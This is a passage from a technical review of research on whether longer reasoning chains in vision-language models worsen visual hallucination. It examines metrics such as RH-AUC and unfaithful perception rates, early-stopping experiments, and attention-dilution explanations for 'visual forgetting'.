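| 1 (shortest) | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 46 | 63 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 50 | 62 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 52 | 58 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 5 (longest) | 49 | 54 | 0.75 | 0 |

Sorting by R puts the lengths in the order 1, 2, 5, 3, 4. The four areas between neighbours are 0.417, 0.125, 0.037 and 0.111, which add up to an RH-AUC of about 0.69.

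The score contains less information about length than its purpose suggests, because sorting by R discards the order of the lengths. A model with the example's five pairs in reverse order would also score 0.69, even though its perception would be least accurate with its shortest chains instead of its longest.

Scaling by each model's own minimum and maximum, as is done here, causes a more serious problem. Suppose a second model has the same R values but every H is 20 points lower, ranging from 34% to 43%. It hallucinates far more at every length, yet its scaled values are identical, so it also scores 0.69. An improvement can even lower the score. If the first model's H at the longest setting rose from 54% to 58% and nothing else changed, its RH-AUC would fall from 0.69 to 0.575, because the range of H would shrink, changing the other scaled values.

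Scaling all models together would avoid this. If the two models in the example were the only ones, H would range from 34% to 63% across both, and they would score about 0.90 and 0.21. But a model whose reasoning accuracy hardly changes with length would then cover only a narrow strip of the R axis, so its area would be small however good it was.

Liu and colleagues give comparability across models as the reason for the scaling, but their definition doesn't specify which version they used. Their results look more like scaling within each model. The table shows five of the nine models:

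| Model | Perception accuracy (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Mean tokens, perception | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-R1-3B | 48.7 | 43.8 | 122 | 0.46 |
| Ocean-R1-3B | 52.8 | 45.6 | 131 | 0.53 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | 55.7 | 44.2 | 163 | 0.46 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | 63.3 | 50.4 | 110 | 0.52 |
| Ocean-R1-7B | 62.3 | 51.8 | 90 | 0.63 |

ThinkLite-VL-7B beats Ocean-R1-3B by more than ten points on perception and almost five on reasoning, but its RH-AUC is slightly lower. R1-OneVision-7B is seven points better than LLM-R1-3B on perception and level with it overall. Pooled scaling could produce these results only if the models' accuracy varied with length in very different ways. Whichever version is right, RH-AUC doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates, and the plain accuracy figures are better for that.

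It's also unclear what comparing the two halves "at the same length" means when a model normally writes 110 tokens about a photograph and 435 about a reasoning problem. Matching token counts always puts one of the two tasks far from the model's normal behaviour, while matching a setting such as α leaves the lengths different.

Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models generally balance the two abilities better. The six 7B models average about 0.55 on RH-AUC and the three 3B models about 0.49, but R1-OneVision-7B is level with the weakest 3B model. The closest comparison is between the two versions of Ocean-R1, which score 0.53 at 3B and 0.63 at 7B, but the larger version also writes chains about a third shorter, so size isn't the only difference. The raw curves for the reasoning half of RH-Bench are better evidence. As chains grow, the 7B models' accuracy stays fairly steady, while the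 3B models' accuracy drops noticeably. Scaling accuracy within each model would hide this difference, because it stretches a small variation to the same range as a large one.

### Do longer chains do more harm?

The reasoning chains in these experiments averaged under 190 tokens for perception questions and reached at most about 300 in the steering experiments. Newer models often write thousands of tokens, and the curves can't be extrapolated to chains that long.

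Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, tested somewhat longer chains. They prompted instruction-tuned models, not thinking versions, to think step by step. Each model ran once with a limit of 1,024 tokens and once with a limit of 300. When the limit cut off a chain before the answer, they gave the partial chain back to the model and asked only for the answer, so a missing answer didn't automatically count as an error.

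The table shows how many points each model gained from the higher limit. WeMath and LogicVista test mathematics and logic.

| Model | RealWorldQA | HallusionBench | WeMath | LogicVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.1 | −1.4 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.0 | −1.2 | +5.6 | +2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −2.2 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −0.8 | +0.4 | +11.3 | +7.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.8 | +2.1 | +6.0 | +0.4 |
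| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.0 | +1.6 | +7.3 | +3.1 |

The extra tokens helped most models with mathematics but did little for perception. Sammani and colleagues conclude that models lose focus when they have more tokens than they need. For a single chain of reasoning, these results support only the weaker claim that the extra tokens mostly don't help with perception questions. On HallusionBench, the higher limit slightly lowered the scores of all three Qwen2.5-VL models and slightly raised those of all three Qwen3-VL models. Chance could explain many of these differences, but they are a reason not to assume that results from Qwen2.5-VL, which most of the controlled evidence comes from, also hold for Qwen3-VL.

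Whether a model reasoned at all affected its accuracy more than the limit on its reasoning length did. Step-by-step prompting lowered RealWorldQA scores, compared with direct answers, in six of the seven Qwen models that Sammani and colleagues tested. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 70.2% to 65.9%, and cutting its chains at 300 tokens raised the score by only 0.1 points. The rest of the drop must therefore have come from the first 300 tokens or from the change of prompt. Many of this model's chains may have ended before 300 tokens, in which case the lower limit would not have affected them.

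Repeated revision lowered accuracy much more. In self-refinement, a model writes a reasoning chain and is then prompted to improve it. This lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on RealWorldQA by 22 points, to 48.0%, and the 32B and 72B versions lost about 20 points each. The Qwen3-VL models lost only about one to six points. Limiting the 7B model to 300 tokens again recovered almost none of the loss, so the requests to revise seem to matter more than the amount of text. This is another reason to be careful with experiments that lengthen a chain by appending "Wait".

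According to Qwen's release notes, the developers used reinforcement learning to improve Qwen2.5-VL-32B's mathematical abilities. The 7B version had no such training, so accuracy on perception questions can drop even in a model without it. Sammani and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMStar and RealWorldQA. The problem was less pronounced in that model, though some of the methods still lowered its scores.

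With budgets in the thousands of tokens, results depend heavily on the task. *PerceptionComp* (2026) uses questions about videos in which the answer depends on several observations, such as who did something, when, and in relation to what. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash improved steadily as its thinking budget rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, more than twenty times the length of the longest perception chains in Liu and colleagues' graphs. But a budget is only an upper limit, so the actual chains may have been much shorter. The questions also require the model to keep track of several conditions at once, and longer reasoning could have helped only with that.

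*Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) separates perception from counting more carefully, with questions that ask models to count things in diagrams. A larger thinking budget improved counting once the model had perceived the diagram. This suggests that longer reasoning helps a model use what it has seen, but it isn't evidence that longer reasoning improves perception.

The least favourable results come from misleading questions. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) asks about objects that would plausibly be in the image but aren't, in wording that assumes they are. Turning on reasoning lowered the average accuracy of five models from 60.9% to 40.2%, and longer reasoning didn't close the gap between these questions and easier ones. *PVFH-Bench* attributes this to models carrying the false assumption through their reasoning and treating weak visual evidence as support for it. If that's right, the harm depends on what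 the reasoning starts from, and long reasoning that starts from a correct description of the image might be harmless.

The number of tokens beyond which reasoning starts to reduce accuracy varies. In Liu and colleagues' graphs, accuracy on perception tasks peaks somewhere below 300 tokens. *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* reports that reasoning helps up to about 1,200 to 1,500 tokens, and Gemini-2.5-Flash was still improving on *PerceptionComp* with a budget several times that. All of these studies judge final answers, so accuracy could rise even if the reasoning contains false statements.

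## Where in the chain do visual errors enter, and do they become more frequent?

A longer reasoning chain can contain more visual errors because it contains more statements about the image, even if the model reads the image just as accurately throughout. To show that accuracy falls, a study has to measure how often these statements are wrong at different points in the chain, and few studies do. The closest results disagree. In one, wrong claims cluster near the start of the chain, while in another, a model gets worse at judging statements about the image as its reasoning progresses.

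### Accumulation and drift

Accumulation means that a longer chain has more errors because it has more perception steps, while the chance of error at each step stays the same. Drift means that this chance rises as the chain goes on.

On MMVP, about 8.4% of the perception steps of ThinkLite-VL, a reasoning-trained 7B model, misdescribe the image, according to Uppaal and colleagues. Suppose this rate holds at every position and errors are independent of each other. The probability that a chain with n perception steps contains at least one error is then:

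1 − (1 − 0.084)^n

This comes to 23% for 3 steps and 58% for 10. A study that only checked whether each chain contained a visual error would therefore find long chains much worse than short ones, even with no drift.

The error rate at each position is more informative, because accumulation leaves it flat and drift makes it rise. But the length of the chain may not be what causes a rise, because one mistake can lead to others. Suppose a model gets 8.4% of its perception steps wrong until it makes its first mistake, and 40% wrong after that. Across many chains, the error rate would rise from 8.4% at the first perception step to 13% at the third and 26% at the tenth, even though position itself has no effect. Looking only at chains with no error so far would show that position isn't the cause, because their error rate would stay at 8.4%.

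The steps being compared may also differ in difficulty. Only long chains have a tenth perception step, and long chains tend to come from harder questions. Even within one chain, a model may mention obvious objects first and small details later. A convincing test of drift would compare chains of similar length and ask about equally difficult details at each point.

### Grading each step against the image

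Uppaal and colleagues developed the most direct way to count visual errors within a chain. A judge model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, receives the image, the question and the chain, and works through four tasks:

1. Describe the image.
2. Split the chain into sentences.
3. Label each sentence as perception or reasoning.
4. Label each perception sentence as faithful or unfaithful to the image.

The Unfaithful Perception Rate is the percentage of unfaithful sentences among all perception sentences in a test. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which of two solutions contains more solute. The chain has four sentences: one sets out the task, two count the particles in each solution, and the last chooses Solution A. The annotation lists two perception steps, one of them unfaithful, so the rate for this chain is 50%.

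The visual error rate is measured per perception step, so it doesn't rise just because longer chains accumulate more errors. It would rise with drift, where errors become more frequent as the chain goes on, so a higher rate in a model's longer chains would be some evidence of drift.

The researchers graded four reasoning-trained models, all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They didn't report the rate for the base model, so we can't tell from these results whether training raised it.

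| Model | Test | Unfaithful Perception Rate (%) | Answer accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9 | 30.7 |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2 | 41.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4 | 35.0 |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8 | 50.7 |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4 | 78.7 |
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0 | 55.3 |

Faithful steps do not reliably lead to correct answers. On MMVP, models with more unfaithful steps tend to have more correct answers, with OpenVLThinker having the most of both and MM-Eureka the fewest. Across the three tests, ThinkLite-VL's steps are most faithful on the one where its answers are worst.

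Four models are too few to show that unfaithful steps go with better answers. The pattern may arise because some models describe the image in more detail, which gives them more chances to make mistakes but also to notice the detail needed to answer the question. Even on MMVP, answer accuracy is a poor guide to how often these models misdescribe the image in their reasoning.

### How reliable are the grades?

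To check the judge, Uppaal and colleagues took 300 of ThinkLite-VL's responses to MMEvalPro questions, 100 each from university subjects, school science and visual mathematics. Two annotators, both co-authors, counted the perception steps and the unfaithful steps in every chain. The judge's counts correlated with theirs at 0.93 for perception steps and 0.69 for unfaithful steps. Uppaal and colleagues treat values above 0.6 as acceptable. The correlation for unfaithful steps was 0.73 on the mathematics questions but only 0.56 on school science.

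The judge is therefore good at telling perception from reasoning but only moderately good at spotting errors. The check also compared totals for each chain, not individual sentences. If a chain had one unfaithful step, a judge that marked the wrong sentence would still have agreed perfectly with the annotators. This matters little for estimating an overall rate, but the check doesn't show that the judge can locate errors.

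The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparisons between models. The correlation measure, ICC(3,1), ignores constant differences, so a judge that found one extra error in every chain would get the same score. The annotators found an average of 0.6 unfaithful steps and 3.2 to 3.4 perception steps per chain, which implies that about 18% of perception steps were unfaithful. The judge's rate for the same model on the larger MMEvalPro test was 13.4%, though the questions weren't the same.

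Agreement between judge models doesn't show that their labels are correct either. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reproduced Claude Sonnet 4's labels almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 97.8 out of 100 for unfaithful steps. (F1 combines the share of errors a detector catches with the share of its detections that are correct.) Yet neither model's correlation with the human counts of unfaithful steps exceeded 0.69. The two models come from the same developer and may make the same mistakes.

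The annotators' counts also suggest that errors aren't independent. One chain had eight unfaithful steps, and no chain in the sample had more than 17 steps of any kind. At an error rate of 18%, even a chain of 17 perception steps with independent errors would contain eight or more errors less than 1% of the time. If errors cluster like this, fewer chains contain an error than the formula predicts, but the chains that do tend to contain several.

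An appendix graph shows the number of faithful and unfaithful steps at each position, but the paper doesn't report an error rate by position. Such a rate would be imprecise for late steps, because chains in the annotated sample averaged only 5.7 steps.

The same appendix describes a "context drift", in which the internal signs of an error change as the chain goes on. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise unfaithful steps from the model's internal states, using only the first two steps of each chain. Its AUROC, the detection score introduced earlier, was about ten points lower on later steps. This drift could happen even if errors were equally common throughout the chain, so it does not show that they become more frequent.

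### What early stopping can locate

In early-stopping experiments, Tian and colleagues cut off the reasoning of R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 at commas, full stops and line breaks, and prompted each model to answer immediately.

The resulting accuracy curves drop late, by over two points on MMStar and HallusionBench. They show when answers get worse, which may be long after a visual error enters the chain. A model could misread a chart in its second sentence and not use the number until its tenth. If it were stopped in between, it might still give the right answer, even though the chain already contained the error.

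The researchers gave GPT-5 the image, question, correct answer and reasoning for each of Vision-R1's wrong answers and asked it to identify the main type of error in each. Perception errors accounted for 55.23% and logical errors for 33.05%; the rest were knowledge errors or unclassifiable. A human audit of 500 failures found more than one type of error in fewer than 20, so assigning a single type to each failure probably loses little information. *HopChain* (2026) also reports that perception errors were the largest group of failures in long chains, though it counts hallucinations as a separate category.

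The breakdown includes only wrong answers, so it misses every visual error in a chain that still reached the correct answer. It also doesn't show where in the chain each error occurred.

Tian and colleagues then checked which errors early stopping could have avoided. They call an error recoverable if the model gives the correct answer at any earlier stopping point, and they report that 32.35% of the perception errors were recoverable. That figure doesn't match their introduction, where they write that most perception errors can be corrected this way. The two statements would be consistent if 32.35% were a share of all errors, because that would be about 59% of the perception errors.

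The definition is loose, as the paper acknowledges, because a single lucky guess makes an error count as recoverable. Suppose a model can't read the relevant part of an image and has a 5% chance of guessing the correct answer at each stopping point. With 20 independent guesses, it would be right at least once 64% of the time. Answers at neighbouring stopping points are usually similar, so the true effect of guessing is smaller, but more stopping points still make an error more likely to count as recoverable.

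An appendix gives stricter figures for stopping at a single fixed point:

| Share of the chain completed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable errors (%) | 4.5 | 5.1 | 8.8 | 7.6 | 15.4 |

The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentages of all errors or only of perception errors. If recoveries at the four points were independent, about 24% of errors would be recoverable at at least one point. The actual figure is 15.4%, so many errors must be recoverable at several points. Some of these models' correct early answers were therefore probably not lucky guesses.

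Tian and colleagues interpret the higher figures at 60% and 80% as a sign that the later part of the chain has a particularly strong effect on the model's reliance on the image. But a model that has completed more of its reasoning would be more likely to answer correctly at those points anyway. The figures also leave out answers that were wrong at the stopping point and became right later. The accuracy curves, which include changes in both directions, show a net loss of only a few points.

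*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses a better design for finding what went wrong. It identifies the last point at which stopping would have given the correct answer, then classifies the failure in the text after that point as a visual, calculation or logical error. Unlike a recoverable ratio, this can separate a new misreading from a bad inference based on an earlier one. It covers only chains that would have given the correct answer if stopped earlier but ended with a wrong one.

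### Changing the image or checking the premises

Other tests examine whether a model's reasoning depends on the image, but not where in the chain errors occur. *VFaith* uses an image-editing model, GPT-Image-1, to change a detail that determines the answer to a question, so that a different option becomes correct. After manual checks of the edited images, the test has more than 600 pairs. A model that relies on the image should change its answer when the image changes.

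Every model had to reason before answering, so the comparison between VLAA-Thinker and its base model isolates the effect of training.

| Measure (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VLAA-Thinker |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original images | 67.6 | 72.0 |
| Accuracy on edited images | 60.2 | 65.7 |
| Repeat ratio | 68.9 | 84.5 |
| Accuracy on questions about the edited detail | 16.5 | 31.9 |

The trained model was more accurate on both sets of images and lost slightly less accuracy when the images changed. It also did almost twice as well on 91 questions that asked directly about the edited details. These results don't fit the view that reasoning training makes perception worse.

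The repeat ratio is less favourable. It covers the questions that a model answered correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it, and measures how often the model repeated its original answer. *VFaith* interprets the increase from 68.9% to 84.5% as a sign that the trained model has memorised reasoning patterns instead of learning to perceive better. However, the percentages are consistent with 42 out of 61 questions for the base model and 49 out of 58 for the trained one, a difference of only seven questions. A model could also repeat its answer simply because it didn't notice the edit. Because the benchmark scores only answers, it can't distinguish a model that misread the edited detail at the start from one that lost track of it later.

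MIRAGE, a benchmark with about 1,300 items, also includes step-by-step prompting. According to Zhou and colleagues, it mainly measures how such prompting changes overall performance and doesn't diagnose where particular chains go wrong. If so, it doesn't measure drift either.

Premise-checking graders come closer to locating individual errors. They build on process reward models, which score each step of a solution. A low score from such a model does not show whether the step contains a bad inference or depends on a misreading of the image. A high score can also be wrong. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows an existing grader rewarding a fluent step that assumes a cylindrical hole where the image has none.

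Their method, Explicit Visual Premise Verification (EVPV), separates the two problems. The model that solves the problem must state, for each step, which visual fact the step depends on, if any. A second model independently extracts a list of facts from the image, such as lengths, angles and how the parts of a figure connect. The software compares the two lists and gives each stated premise a support score p between 0 and 1. It then combines the M scores into a single reliability score:

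r = exp[ (1/M) × Σ log(ε + p_j) ]

The tiny constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Because r is a geometric mean, one unsupported premise lowers it sharply. If a solution has three premises with support scores of 0.9, r is about 0.9, and the steps that depend on the image keep 98% of their original scores. If one of the three has no support, r falls to about 0.01 and those steps keep less than 1%, which makes their scores nearly neutral.

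Wang and colleagues tested the method on VisualProcessBench, a collection of mostly mathematical solutions with each step labeled for correctness. Their grader, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged an F1 score of 67.5 across correct and incorrect steps, compared with 62.0 for the earlier grader VisualPRM. Its score fell to 62.1 without the extracted facts and to 59.8 with scrambled facts. Accurate information about the image therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

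Gemini 2.5 Pro also classified the incorrect steps, and human annotators reviewed some of the labels. Misinterpretation of the image was the most common category, as it was among Vision-R1's wrong answers. It includes misread numbers, misidentified objects and misunderstandings of how the parts of a figure relate. This step-level result supports the finding for wrong answers, although most of these problems are mathematical.

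EVPV calculates one reliability score for the whole solution, so it doesn't measure where visual errors occur. A misread number in the eighth step also reduces the score for a correct observation in the first. The paper acknowledges this and proposes a separate reliability score for each step as future work. One of the rules it tests for ranking solutions uses the position of the first bad step, but that step may not be a visual error, and the paper reports only how well the rule selects correct answers.

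### Early mistakes and late ones

*Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) marked the start and end of every wrong claim in 270 reasoning chains and found that these claims were concentrated in the first 20% of the text. This is the clearest evidence against drift as the main source of errors, because a mistake in the first few sentences occurs before the model has written a long chain.

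It doesn't rule out drift, however, because models often describe the image first and reason about it afterwards. In the earlier example with the mugs, all three perception steps came before the three reasoning steps. Early errors can outnumber late ones even if late perception steps are less reliable, as in this hypothetical set of chains:

| | First fifth of the chain | Rest of the chain |
|---|---|---|
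| Perception steps | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong perception steps | 16 | 12 |
| Error rate | 8% | 12% |

The first fifth of the chain contains 57% of the errors, but the error rate is 50% higher in the rest. Testing for drift would require counting the correct statements about the image as well as the wrong ones. The wrong statements may also include reasoning errors.

The same paper measures the model's uncertainty when a hallucination begins, using entropy, which is high when the model gives many possible next tokens similar probabilities. Entropy rose by an average of 0.245 at the first hallucinated token, compared with 0.012 at randomly chosen tokens in correct chains. The difference may be partly an artefact, because a random token often falls in the middle of a word or stock phrase, where there is little uncertainty. Comparing the start of false claims with the start of true ones would be fairer.

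Other work suggests that the kind of step matters more than its position. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) reports that hallucinations are three times as likely around words such as "However" and "Therefore" as in ordinary description, and that more than 70% of errors come immediately after such points of high uncertainty. The two figures may be based on different definitions of these points. If they refer to the same parts of the text, those parts would make up about 44% of it and so wouldn't be rare.

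Ma and colleagues found that R1-OneVision-7B tends to hallucinate in associative steps, which they call divergent thinking. The model that inferred cups from a juice stall made this kind of mistake. If such steps become more common later in a chain, the error rate will rise with position, although the immediate cause is the kind of step the model is taking.

Where an error enters may also affect how much harm it does. An early mistake can influence more of the text that follows, while a late one is closer to the answer. *HIVE* (2026) sets up a test of this using GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet on two specialised datasets. It groups chains by whether the first hallucination comes early, in the middle or late, and compares their accuracy with that of chains without hallucinations. This design does not measure how often errors occur at each position.

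The best evidence for drift comes from an appendix to Tian and colleagues' paper. They had GPT-5 write short statements about each image, half true and half false, without showing it the question. They then interrupted a model's reasoning at different points, inserted one of the statements, and asked the model to judge it yes or no. Because the statements don't come from the chain, the test isn't affected if a model describes easy things first and difficult things later.

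Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on these statements fell as its reasoning progressed, and eventually approached 50%, the level of random guessing. Flaws in the statements can't explain this drop, because in a human check of statements for 250 training examples, about 98% depended on the image and about 97% had the correct label.

The result shows that the model becomes less able to judge statements about the image, but it probably exaggerates the loss of perception. Half the statements are true, so a model that always answered "yes" would also score 50%. The fall could come from a growing tendency to agree as the text gets longer, or from difficulty handling an unrelated statement in the middle of an argument. Separate results for true and false statements would reveal a bias towards "yes". A control with statements about the text of the question would show whether the problem is specific to images.

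The Unfaithful Perception Rate is another reason for caution. The four trained models misdescribed the image in 7% to 22% of their perception steps, which is hard to reconcile with a near-total loss of perception over much of the chain. Both results could be right if most perception steps come early, or if the trained models differ from the base model in how much perception they lose.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the base model, so the reasoning training that other groups later applied to it can't have caused the fall in its accuracy. Training with an outcome reward might make the fall steeper or shallower, but Tian and colleagues show the curve for only one trained model. They gave that model an additional reward for judging such statements correctly, and its accuracy stayed at about 90% throughout.

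## Why might a longer chain weaken the model's use of the image?

The most common explanation is that as the model's own text accumulates, it attends less to the image and relies more on what it has already written and what usually goes with that. For example, after mentioning a juice stall, it might mention cups because juice stalls usually have them. Liu and colleagues favour this explanation, as do Tian and colleagues, who call the effect visual forgetting.

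### What the attention measurements show

To produce the next token, each layer of the model takes a weighted average of information from the earlier tokens. It gives each token j a relevance score s_j and turns the scores into weights:

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The weights add up to 1, and the image's share of attention is the total weight on the image tokens. Each layer does this calculation in several parallel units called attention heads, and researchers usually average the share over heads and often over layers.

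Liu and colleagues compared a reasoning-trained model with a base model layer by layer. The base model gave the image a fairly high and stable share of attention from the early to the middle layers. The trained model gave the image a low share, which fell further in the deeper layers, and gave more attention to the instruction. In an example heatmap, the base model's attention was focused on the important parts of the image, while the trained model's was scattered.

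They also made the trained model reason for longer by steering its hidden states. They illustrate the effect with a single question about whether an image contains a grey wall. The model identified the wall correctly with its normal reasoning. When it reasoned for longer, it attended less to the image and more to the end of the user's instruction.

Tian and colleagues tracked attention as the text grew, again in a single example. They followed Vision-R1 through the first 250 tokens of its response to a randomly chosen MathVerse problem. The share of attention on the image fell markedly and was negligible by the end.

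*Don't Blink* measured attention at seven points in each response, for nine combinations of model and dataset. In every combination, the image's share of attention was lower at the end than at the start in at least 94% of responses.

Some papers instead use "decay" for a fall from the early layers to the deep ones, which isn't evidence about the effect of a longer chain. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports this fall in Qwen2.5-VL and the older LLaVA-1.5, and finds it more severe on MathVista than on a task about differences between images. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* attributes it to early layers extracting visual evidence and deep layers working mostly with text.

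### How much of the decline is arithmetic?

The image's share of attention can fall as the chain grows, even if the model keeps scoring tokens the same way. *Look on Demand* (2026) explains that the number of image tokens is fixed, while every new text token adds a term to the denominator of the attention softmax. The table shows this effect for a hypothetical case with 1,000 image tokens and 50 question tokens.

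| Generated tokens | Image share if all tokens get equal weight | Image share if each text token gets 50 times the weight of an image token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 29% |
| 100 | 87% | 12% |
| 250 | 77% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 2% |
| 4,000 | 20% | 0.5% |

The last column is closer to real models, since Tian and colleagues found that the share typically lies between 0 and 0.3. In this example, the share falls from 29% to 6% over 250 tokens even though the model favours text over the image by the same factor throughout. Their graph therefore can't distinguish forgetting from dilution.

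*Don't Blink* tries to rule out a harmless explanation by measuring attention only to the part of the image that contains the relevant evidence. That attention fell by 53% to 91%, which the paper interprets as disengagement from the evidence. But this measure is also a share of all attention, so it falls as generated tokens take up more of the total. If every token received equal attention, the share going to any part of the image would fall by 77% between 100 and 4,000 generated tokens.

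Dilution could still do harm, because less of the information reaching the next layer comes from the image. A model could compensate by scoring image tokens higher. In the example, the text grows 27-fold between 100 and 4,000 generated tokens, so adding about 3.3 (the natural logarithm of 27) to every image token's score would keep the image's share constant.

A better test of forgetting would compare attention to the image with attention to the question. The number of question tokens is also fixed, so dilution shrinks both shares in proportion. If the image loses attention relative to the question, the model is weighting the two differently, which dilution alone would not cause. Liu and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since attention to the instruction rose while attention to the image fell. But for longer reasoning, the evidence is the grey-wall example, where steering may have shifted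 attention directly.

The comparison with the base model has a different problem, because the trained model writes more text before it answers. Researchers could solve this by giving both models the same text to read and measuring attention at the same points in that text.

Dilution affects all image tokens equally, so it does not explain shifts of attention within the image. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) compares models answering directly with the same models reasoning first, and finds that reasoning moves attention towards irrelevant regions. In every model tested, correct answers came with more attention to the relevant regions than incorrect answers did. Easy questions may partly explain this correlation, because both the relevant region and the answer are obvious.

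### Does the model still need the image?

Falling attention to the image matters only if the later reasoning still needs it. *GeoReason* (2026) cites an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which removing the image partway through the reasoning lowered accuracy on MathVista-Hard only from 43.1% to 40.9%. The later reasoning evidently made little use of the image, but it may not have needed to. Once a model has written down the lengths and angles in a diagram, for example, it can calculate the answer without the image.

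One result contradicts the simplest version of the forgetting account. *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* tracked attention to the image in Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct on 2,000 questions. When the model answered correctly, this attention started higher but dropped quickly and stayed low, whereas when it answered wrongly, attention fell more slowly and remained higher late in the chain.

The paper concludes that the wrong answers involved prolonged but ineffective use of the image. The model may also keep attending to images that are hard to read. Either way, low attention late in a chain isn't by itself a sign of a problem.

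### Making the model look again

Tian and colleagues tested their explanation by intervening at four roughly evenly spaced points in the chain. They either showed the model a lower-resolution copy of the image or inserted a sentence such as "I have to look back". In the example they plotted, both interventions immediately raised attention to the image.

Accuracy improved too. The table shows the gains in percentage points on two mathematical benchmarks and two that depend more on vision.

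| Benchmark | VLAA-Thinker, sentence | VLAA-Thinker, image | Vision-R1, sentence | Vision-R1, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Geometry3k | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| MMStar | +1.4 | +3.2 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| HallusionBench | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 | +2.3 |

Showing the image again gained about 1.5 points on average, and the inserted sentence gained about 0.6. Tian and colleagues conclude from these gains that visual forgetting is "the fundamental cause" that keeps reasoning from reaching its full potential on visual tasks. The gains suggest that the models had been underusing the image, but they don't establish that forgetting is the fundamental cause.

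The effect is small compared with the number of errors. Vision-R1 gets about half of the questions on these four benchmarks wrong, and showing the image again corrects a net 1.4 answers per 100 questions. If about 55% of its failures are perception errors, as in the earlier breakdown, this fixes around one in twenty perception errors. But showing a low-resolution image at four points is a weak intervention, and a stronger one might fix more.

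The effect looks larger compared with the late decline in accuracy, which was a little over two points on MMStar and HallusionBench. Forgetting could therefore explain much of that decline without explaining most visual errors.

Showing the image again later might help even a model that has forgotten nothing, just as rereading a question can help a person who remembers it. Showing the image twice at the start would test this. If that helped as much as showing it again later, forgetting wouldn't explain the improvement.

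The repeated image arrives in a new user message, so the interruption itself may also matter. In Shi and colleagues' image-swapping experiment, a user message asking the model to re-examine the image was enough to restore most of its accuracy. A fair control would be a new user message without the image.

The same experiment is evidence against dilution as the main problem. The model could still use the image once the user asked, so the long text hadn't made the image inaccessible. The model failed to use it only while continuing its own reasoning.

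More attention to the image isn't enough. When Tian and colleagues rewarded it during training, average accuracy rose only from 51.6% to 51.8%. *ReGround* (2026) finds that the benefit of looking at the image again depends on how well the model first diagnoses its own error.

### Building on an early misreading

A competing explanation is that the model misreads the image once, early in the chain, and later steps build on the mistake. A longer chain would then do harm by elaborating on the error, and the model's perception of the image need not get any worse. This would fit the finding that wrong claims cluster in the first fifth of the chain. It would also explain why stopping a chain at any one fixed point corrected fewer than 9% of errors, since the misreading would often have already happened.

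Ma and colleagues measured what R1-OneVision-7B attends to when it writes its final answer. Not counting attention to the instructions, less than 4% went to the image and nearly all the rest went to the model's reasoning. They concluded from this, and from the strong correlation between hallucinations in the chain and in the answer, that the answer's errors come from the chain.

The correlation may also arise because some images are hard and the model misreads them both in the chain and in the answer. One could test this by correcting a false statement in the chain and seeing whether the answer changes. Shi and colleagues did roughly the reverse by swapping the image, which made earlier statements false. Accuracy fell, which is good evidence that models build on false descriptions, but it doesn't show how often they produce such descriptions on their own.

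Tian and colleagues' human audit is of limited help here. Among the few failures with both a perception error and a logical error, the perception error came first in seven cases and the logical error in five. But a model that misreads an angle and then calculates correctly from the wrong value has made only a perception error, so the audit would miss most cases of this kind.

### Contradicting a correct perception

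Reasoning can also go wrong after the model has read the image correctly. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) gives a geometry example in which two angles each measure 55°. The reasoning-trained model Vision-SR1 states both values correctly, then uses 125° for one of them in its derivation and never corrects the error. The paper calls this failure the perception–reasoning disconnect.

To measure this, the researchers used 788 MathVerse problems whose questions contain no text about the figure, so the model has to read everything from the image. Gemini-3-Flash, which had the correct answers, listed the visual facts for each problem. It then checked whether each response stated the critical facts correctly, and whether the response later used them as premises without changing or contradicting them.

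| Model | Mean tokens | Facts stated correctly (%) | Stated facts then used faithfully (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-SR1-7B | 597 | 74.6 | 49.4 | 41.8 |
| Vision-R1-7B | 526 | 70.2 | 54.3 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 401 | 65.2 | 63.3 | 26.5 |
| Base trained with VPPO | 382 | 65.1 | 62.9 | 41.9 |
| Base trained with Faithful-MR1 | 325 | 61.3 | 66.7 | 45.1 |

VPPO and Faithful-MR1 are training methods meant to strengthen the model's use of the image.

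The models that write more also state more of the facts correctly, which would be surprising if long reasoning mainly made them use the image less. However, the measure doesn't count false statements, and a model that writes more has more chances to mention each fact.

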